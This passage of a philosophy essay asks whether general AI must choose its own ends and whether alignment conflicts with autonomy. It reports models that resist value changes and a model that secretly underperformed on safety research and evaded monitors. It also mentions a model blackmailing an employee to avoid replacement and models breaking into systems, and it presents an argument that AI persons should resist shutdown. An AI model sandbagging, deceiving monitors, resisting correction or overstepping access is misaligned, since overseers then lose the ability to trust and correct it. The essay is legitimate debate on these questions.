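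Here μ is the average utility of an outcome, σ is how much that utility varies between occasions, and Φ converts the result into a probability using the bell curve. If x has an average utility of 1 and y of 0, and σ is 1 for both, the AI should choose x about 76% of the time. The formula would fit badly if the AI answered at random, or if it preferred x to y, y to z and z to x.

Larger models fitted better than smaller ones, which suggests that models' preferences become more coherent as they become more capable. No developer would have asked for some of these preferences. Some models valued human lives differently depending on the country, and some put the wellbeing of an AI above that of some people. Larger models were also more opposed to having their values changed, which is roughly what one would expect from the finality argument.

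Forced-choice questions can make an indifferent model appear to have preferences. A model may also answer questions about saving lives consistently without ever acting on those answers. Even if the preferences are real, the model hasn't necessarily chosen them. Training produced them, so they are installed goals in the sense used here, although the developers didn't intend them. People similarly acquire prejudices from their surroundings, and having them doesn't prove autonomy.

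The findings are more helpful to a defender of self-chosen ends in another respect, because a model with a rich set of fairly stable preferences has the several ends that Richardson's kind of deliberation requires.

### Why disobedience is not yet a choice of ends

In November 2026 OpenAI described a model that appeared to be acting on a concern of its own. According to its *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026), staff had noticed GPT-6 Astra abandoning solutions that worked and inventing obstacles. They gave it matched coding tasks, described either as safety research or as research to make AI more capable. The model completed about 10% of the graded items in the safety version and about 16% in the other. It did not say that it was doing worse work, and OpenAI's monitoring systems mostly failed to detect the underperformance. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, showed essentially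 no gap.

The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the work. Some tasks involved work such as teaching models to evade monitors, and OpenAI said that an open refusal would arguably have been right in many such cases. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, but OpenAI could not find the exact cause.

The model did better on similar tasks with a different description, so in Harding and Sharadin's terms it had the capability but didn't try on the tasks where it scored lower.

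The model was plainly not doing what people had asked, but it had not necessarily chosen its own ends. Suppose the malaria assistant stopped sending the charity its monthly reports. It might have worked out that writing them delayed the vaccine, and so disobeyed the charity to serve the charity's own goal. A quirk of its training might have made it avoid long documents. Or it might care about the privacy of the patients described in the reports because its developers had taught it to. In none of these cases would it have adopted a new final goal, though in the last it would have weighed one end against another.

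In *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue*, an essay written with Nobel Suhendra, Archer (2026) goes further and treats such incidents as signs of limited intelligence. They include an Anthropic model that blackmailed an employee to avoid being replaced and OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face's systems. The essay argues that a truly general intelligence would notice when a plan had become absurd and ask what the instruction was for. It calls language models "plot extenders", which continue a story already under way but cannot question it.

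The mathematical results do not bear on this version of the competence reading, because writing a proof rarely requires asking whether the problem was a mistake. A model that blackmails people has also quite plausibly failed to understand what its employers want. But an assistant that paused to clarify a command would still be serving the charity's purpose. GPT-6 Astra's ethical doubts fit the essay badly, since a model that doubts whether a task is right seems to be questioning the plot.

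OpenAI could investigate whether the model was really acting on those doubts. Researchers could give it tasks that are called safety research but raise no ethical problem, such as tidying a harmless data set, and give it good reason to believe the tasks are harmless. If the gap in its performance closed, its doubts were probably part of the cause, and the model would have set aside its instructions for a reason, as a person might. That would be much closer to what Richardson describes than anything in a maze or on a simulated island, even though the values behind the reason came from training. If it still did poor work whenever it saw the word "safety", the poor work would be a bad habit rather than a response to its doubts.

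## Whether an aligned general AI is a contradiction

Suppose that a general AI must be able to set its own final goals. *Why care about AI personhood*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, restates the alignment problem under a similar assumption, that people will soon build self-aware AI persons who reflect on their goals and values. Engineers could not align such a system just by giving it a goal, because it might drop the goal. But an aligned general AI would be a contradiction only if aligning a system took away its ability to choose its goals, and that depends on what "aligned" means.

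### Four meanings of "aligned"

Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, point out that alignment is a relation, so people who use the word should say what they want to align and with what. They describe three ideals that researchers pursue under this name. Under the first, an AI is aligned if it does what we want, so any clumsy robot counts as slightly misaligned. Under the second, an AI is misaligned if using it creates or worsens harmful social trends, as a recommender system may do even while maximising clicks as its designers wanted. Under the third, an AI is misaligned if it optimises for undesirable effects in the real world, and the fear is that a powerful system would hide its objective until nobody could interfere.

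These ideals can conflict. A model that invents fewer facts is better by the first two, but it may worry people who fear an AI takeover, because it is also more competent. None of the three definitions depends on who chose the system's goals.

The table divides alignment differently, to bring out what matters for full autonomy, the ability to decide one's own final goals or principles.

| What "aligned" means | Does it conflict with full autonomy? | Why |
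|---|---|---|
| Unconditional obedience | Yes | Whoever gives the orders can also order a change of goals |
| Sharing human values | Not necessarily | The system may adopt these values, or keep them, after its own reflection |
| Limits on permissible means | Not necessarily | Many ends remain open, and the system may accept the limits itself |
| Acceptable conduct nearly all the time | Not necessarily | This concerns what the system does, not what it is able to choose |

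An unconditionally obedient assistant would stop caring about malaria and start caring about tax law if the charity told it to, so the charity would have decided its final goal. An autonomous agent can still choose to obey someone, as a monk does when he vows to obey his abbot. But if the monk would leave the monastery when the abbot told him to poison the well, his obedience is conditional. If he somehow made himself unable to refuse any order, he would have chosen to give up his autonomy.

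"Sharing human values" is ambiguous. Two brothers who both want the family farm have the same desire and may fight over it. Alignment researchers usually want an AI to care about what happens to people, not to want for itself what they want. Ethical Systems' *Against the "Value Alignment" of Future Artificial Intelligence* objects that human values "aren't all that great", given our prejudices and our readiness to destroy the environment for short-term gain. An AI that examined our values might drop some of these and keep its concern for people's welfare. Alignment would conflict with full autonomy only if it required the AI to keep our values whatever it came to think of them.

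Limits on means are harder to classify. A rule against lying, stealing and killing leaves the assistant free to work on almost anything. But full autonomy covers principles as well as goals, and a limit on means is a principle. If the assistant's makers leave it unable to question the rule, they take away part of its autonomy. The assistant keeps that autonomy if it adopts the rule for its own reasons, as Kant thought every rational agent should adopt the moral law, or if the limit is external, like a locked door or a law. Laws against fraud, for example, restrict how scientists work without deciding what they want to find out.

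### How the parasitologist chose her career

The charity's parasitologist chose her own career, and could have become a cellist, a farmer or a barrister instead. She never considered becoming a burglar, although she is clever and patient and would probably have been good at it. Her friends could have predicted when she was eighteen that she wouldn't consider it. Her good character ruled out some careers but left her hundreds of others, and few people would say it made her less free.

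She is not aligned with the charity if alignment means unconditional obedience, because she would resign if it told her to falsify a trial. But she shares most of its values, uses honest means and behaves acceptably nearly all the time. The charity gives her the keys to the laboratory without proof that she will never misuse them.

Full autonomy is an ability, whereas the last three senses of alignment describe what an agent values or does. A parasitologist can be able to choose a cruel end and never choose one. To derive a contradiction, a critic has to define an aligned agent as one that is unable to choose badly. Some safety researchers would like that guarantee, since a superintelligent AI could do far more harm than a malicious parasitologist. But an agent can be trustworthy without a guarantee, as the parasitologist who never chooses a cruel end is.

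The comparison with a person shows only that someone can choose their own ends and still behave well. It gives no reason to expect the same of an AI, whose training may be very different from a person's upbringing.

### Minai's trade-off

Minai thinks that nobody can build a capable general agent and be sure that it will behave well. He distinguishes safety attributes (S-attributes) from performance attributes (P-attributes). The S-attributes include obedience, reliability, honesty, transparency and concern for others. The thirteen P-attributes, which make an agent good at complicated work in the real world, include autonomy, self-motivation, creativity, imagination, introspection, versatility and lifelong learning. He asks whether an agent with all the P-attributes can also have all the S-attributes.

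Minai begins with an agent that has only the S-attributes. It would be harmless but not very useful, because people can't specify an objective completely enough to rule out every harmful way of achieving it, and the agent would keep meeting situations that nobody had planned for. It therefore has to work out much of its behaviour itself, which requires the P-attributes. But these would also allow it to deceive, disobey and cause harm. An assistant that can anticipate how a parasite will evade a drug could also imagine how to evade an auditor. Minai calls such abilities "features, not bugs" for any intelligent agent in a dangerous world.

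Learning makes alignment harder, because the agent's values could change with experience. The agent might also have senses, needs and possible actions so unlike ours that we would lack shared concepts for discussing values. Minai concludes that designers must trade safety against usefulness and can hope only for bounded alignment, the last sense in the table.

This is a strong argument that perfect alignment cannot be guaranteed. Minai sometimes goes further and calls an agent with the P-attributes "fundamentally incompatible" with perfect alignment. But an agent that is able to deceive people may still be honest. The parasitologist can think of many ways to cheat, which is partly why she is good at spotting errors in other people's trials. Her imagination makes her honesty harder to prove, even if she is perfectly honest.

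Minai's trade-off also doesn't depend on an AI choosing its final goals, so someone who rejects the whole case for self-chosen ends can accept it. He uses "autonomy" to mean the ability to act "without continuous guidance", which is weak autonomy. A ship's captain before radio had a lot of this autonomy, yet he might have obeyed every order that reached him. An assistant with a permanently fixed vaccine goal would need most of the P-attributes, and it could do harm if its objective were badly specified or if it met a situation nobody had foreseen.

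One of Minai's reasons is that a universally aligned AGI is no more realistic than a universally aligned human being, because people disagree about values. That is true, but it has little to do with general intelligence. If perfect alignment means behaving in a way that everyone approves of, even a machine as simple as a beer vending machine fails, because some people will object to it.

Bounded alignment is a more sensible aim, although it is defined by how often an agent misbehaves and not how badly. If an agent takes 1,000 actions a day and one in a million is unacceptable, it will do something unacceptable about once every three years, which compares well with most people. But Minai expects there may be millions or even billions of such agents, and a million of them would do 1,000 unacceptable things a day. The public might tolerate 1,000 rude emails a day but not 1,000 poisonings, so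 it would want much stricter limits on the worst actions.

Minai also proposes ways to achieve bounded alignment. He objects to the usual practice of training a model on huge amounts of data and then teaching it how to behave, which he compares to civilising an adult raised by wolves. He says this produces superficial alignment that users can remove. He would instead teach values in stages from the beginning, much as people house-train a puppy before it has many other choices to make, and embed them so deeply that the agent finds violating them "mentally intolerable". He would also make AI agents more like animals in their drives and ways of processing information, so that they and people could understand each other better.

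He warns that even this could fail under stress or bad influences, as a good upbringing sometimes does in people. But he clearly thinks a general agent could be well behaved, since he would have no reason to suggest a method if he thought the idea contradictory.

### Who can withdraw the instructions

The arguments so far treat autonomy as the power to choose one's goals. Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, instead defines it by who has authority over the agent. An agent is delegated if someone holds a mandate over it, meaning a revocable authorisation that sets out what the agent may do on that person's behalf. If nobody holds one, the agent is autonomous, "even if its goals originally came from outside".

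Suppose the charity gave the malaria assistant an endowment and then dissolved, leaving nobody with authority over the work. The assistant would become autonomous in Ferreira's sense while doing exactly what the charity had built it to do. If the assistant had instead chosen for itself to fight malaria and then accepted a contract that the charity could cancel, it would be a delegated agent with a self-chosen goal.

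Deutsch would hardly be satisfied with this kind of autonomy, because Ferreira's own example of an autonomous agent is a program that learns a game by playing against itself and can't decide to do something else. Ferreira's definition therefore doesn't refute the claim that generality requires self-chosen ends. It does help answer the claim about alignment, because it separates the origin of a goal from the authority to stop someone pursuing it. The charity could keep that authority over its laboratory even if it had no say in what the assistant ultimately cared about, much as employers do with their staff.

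In Ferreira's view, nothing anyone says to an autonomous agent counts as a command, but outside norms and the agent's own commitments can still limit what it may do. He also wants every agent, autonomous or not, to have an identifiable owner who can shut it down. Revoking a mandate ends an agent's authority to act for somebody, whereas shutting the agent down ends its operation. Shutdown has no equivalent in ordinary employment, and an agent under constant threat of it might not feel very autonomous, whatever its legal position.

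*AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* distinguishes systems that achieve set objectives, systems that also adapt to changes around them, and systems that develop their own objectives. It calls systems of the last kind "fully autonomous" only if they operate without responsible human oversight. So the paper's case against full autonomy would not rule out an AI that set its own ends under such oversight.

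The paper offers twelve arguments for keeping people in charge. The first is that an AI might replace its assigned goal with one that threatened humanity. Another is that systems that learn from human data can learn human prejudice and deception. Since these faults have persisted in people for generations, the paper identifies no date after which oversight would become unnecessary. It adds that even weapons that could adapt but not develop their own objectives could threaten humanity if nobody responsible supervised them. This last argument is a good reason to supervise powerful systems whether or not they choose their own ends.

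*The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy* argues, on the other side, that we should not discriminate against cognitively sophisticated beings purely because of what they are made of, and that people could still thrive in a world dominated by AIs, partly through the wealth AIs would create. The principle is attractive but doesn't settle the matter, because people could supervise an AI for reasons other than what it is made of. A hospital supervises its new surgeons closely because it doesn't yet know how good they are, and the same reason could apply to an AI.

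If generality required freedom from all oversight, the case against full autonomy would also be a case against building general AI. But an aligned general AI would still be possible, because an unsupervised agent can behave well.

### Whether making a willing servant would wrong it

Deutsch compares a shackled AGI to a slave. Philosophers have examined a harder case, in which the AI is delighted to serve. They mean future systems that matter morally for their own sake, and many people doubt that any current AI does.

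Bales imagines AI servants about as intelligent as people, who enjoy their work, never do anything immoral and could leave whenever they liked, but never will because they want only to serve. He objects that all their desires are derivative. A servant wants to vacuum, for example, because somebody else wants a clean room. He compares such a servant to the philosopher Thomas Hill's example of a deferential wife, who buys the clothes her husband prefers, though she has some wishes of her own and the AI has none.

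Bales thinks that such an AI would lack self-respect, because it would not treat its own value as independent of other people's whims. Makers who deliberately caused this lack of self-respect would fail his test of respecting a new being's agency. But he suspects that a being with designed goals could still be autonomous if its maker chose those goals for the being's own flourishing and left it substantial freedom to decide how to flourish.

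Schwitzgebel (2025), in *Against Designing "Safe" and "Aligned" AI Persons (Even If They're Happy)*, illustrates a similar objection with Klara, the robot companion in Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*. Klara is perceptive, affectionate and wholly devoted to a girl called Josie, and she would gladly die to make Josie's life slightly better. She makes nobody in the story unhappy, but Schwitzgebel calls creating her an atrocity, because her makers gave her the intelligence to recognise her own worth but not the emotional capacity to do so.

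He calls an AI "safe" if people can rely on it not to act against human interests, and "aligned" if its goals match human goals. His argument has two premises.

1. Safe and aligned AI systems cannot reject their designers' values and rebel against oppression.
2. Any AI with humanlike moral standing should be able to do both.
3. So no AI with humanlike moral standing should be safe and aligned.

Schwitzgebel's conclusion is about what people ought to build. Klara has humanlike intelligence and is about as aligned as an agent could be, so his complaint makes sense only if something like her could exist. People practised slavery even though it was wrong, and an aligned general AI could likewise be wrong to build without being a contradiction.

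Schwitzgebel's conclusion leaves more room for alignment than it seems to, because he defines the word strictly. He describes a man called Cam, who has cleared up the student cafeteria at Schwitzgebel's university since graduating there in the 1980s. Cam likes the job, stops professors for short intellectual conversations and spends his weekends riding his motorcycle through the desert. Schwitzgebel says that a robot who chose a similar life would have self-respect but would be neither safe nor aligned. It would refuse to give up its motorcycle just because somebody else wanted it, and it would quit if its working conditions became bad enough. But if alignment only required acceptable conduct nearly all the time, Cam would easily count as aligned.

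Schwitzgebel and Ferreira disagree about what should happen when people treat an AI badly. Schwitzgebel thinks AI persons should be inclined to resist being reprogrammed or shut down, and even to use harmful means if the situation warrants it. Ferreira wants every agent to have an owner who can shut it down. If an AI were a person, its makers might have to choose between respecting a serious moral claim and keeping one of their main safeguards.

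### Petersen's defence of robot servants

In *Designing People to Serve*, Petersen defends making such servants. He imagines a machine, the Person-o-Matic, that can make people of flesh or metal with any desires the user selects. The first buttons make people much like us. Others make people who love mathematics or sculpture, then people who love helping others, and finally people who love doing laundry. Most of us would hesitate to press the last buttons, but Petersen finds it surprisingly hard to say why pressing them would be wrong if pressing the earlier ones is not.

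Petersen considers the objection that designing a being's desires takes away its autonomy. Natural selection might one day produce humans who love mathematics much more than we do, and they would presumably be as free as we are. The Person-o-Matic could make an exact copy of one of them, and Petersen thinks it would be odd to call the original free and the copy unfree. Bales can answer that autonomy depends partly on a being's history and its relations with others, so exact copies may differ in autonomy even though they have the same abilities.

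A Kantian might object that we would be using the laundry-lover merely as a means. Petersen replies that it would be pursuing its own end, and that we would be respecting that end by letting it do the laundry. He even thinks that if clothes went out of fashion, we would owe it some clothes dirtied just so it could wash them.

He also asks who the victim would be. The laundry-lover could not complain that it might have been a sculptor, because pressing the sculptor button would have produced somebody else. Bales replies that an act can be wrong without leaving anyone worse off. A husband may wrong his wife by changing her restaurant order to a healthier dish while she is out of the room, even if the change does her no harm. And a couple who had a child in order to sell it into slavery would act wrongly even if the child preferred that life to not existing.

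Petersen's comparison with Labradors is less successful. Breeders gave them a love of fetching because it was useful, and few people think this wrongs the dogs. Bales points out that a Labrador has many other desires and often wants to fetch long after its owner has had enough. This makes it much more independent than the servants he objects to.

In his 2007 article on robot servitude, Petersen distinguishes a servant, who wants to do the work, from a slave, who must do it against his will. He accepts that a laundry robot might reason itself out of its love of laundry, though it would find this about as hard as people find giving up food or sex. Anyone who then made it carry on would be enslaving it, so Petersen does not defend unconditional obedience. He also admits that people would have strong economic motives for believing robot servitude acceptable, and advises erring on the safe side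 if the controversy persists.

Pruss (2026) objects more broadly that making a person to serve any purpose of ours treats that person as a mere means, even if our purpose is for the person to live freely. If he is right, building the free AGI that Deutsch wants would be as wrong as building a laundry-lover. But couples also have children for reasons of their own, such as wanting company for an only child, and we don't usually think this wrongs the new baby.

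### What makers could still install

People who accept Schwitzgebel's argument can either give AI persons proper self-respect or build only systems that are not persons, which may be as obedient as their makers like. Since it may be very hard to tell which systems are persons, he advises against designing an AI to be safe and aligned unless we know that it lacks humanlike moral standing. He allows exceptions, such as when only a safe and aligned superintelligence could save humanity.

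Makers who chose the first option would still want their AI persons to be decent. Minai's plan to make some violations intolerable to an agent might then raise Mele's worry about installed desires that a being can't shed. A built-in horror of killing would seem to be such a desire, even though it has nothing to do with serving anyone.

But the parasitologist probably couldn't shed her horror of poisoning people, and nobody thinks she needs to be freed from it. On Mele's account, a desire that someone can't shed may still be legitimate if it grew out of her own control over her mental life. An AI that learned its values in stages and helped work them out might develop the same horror in the same way.
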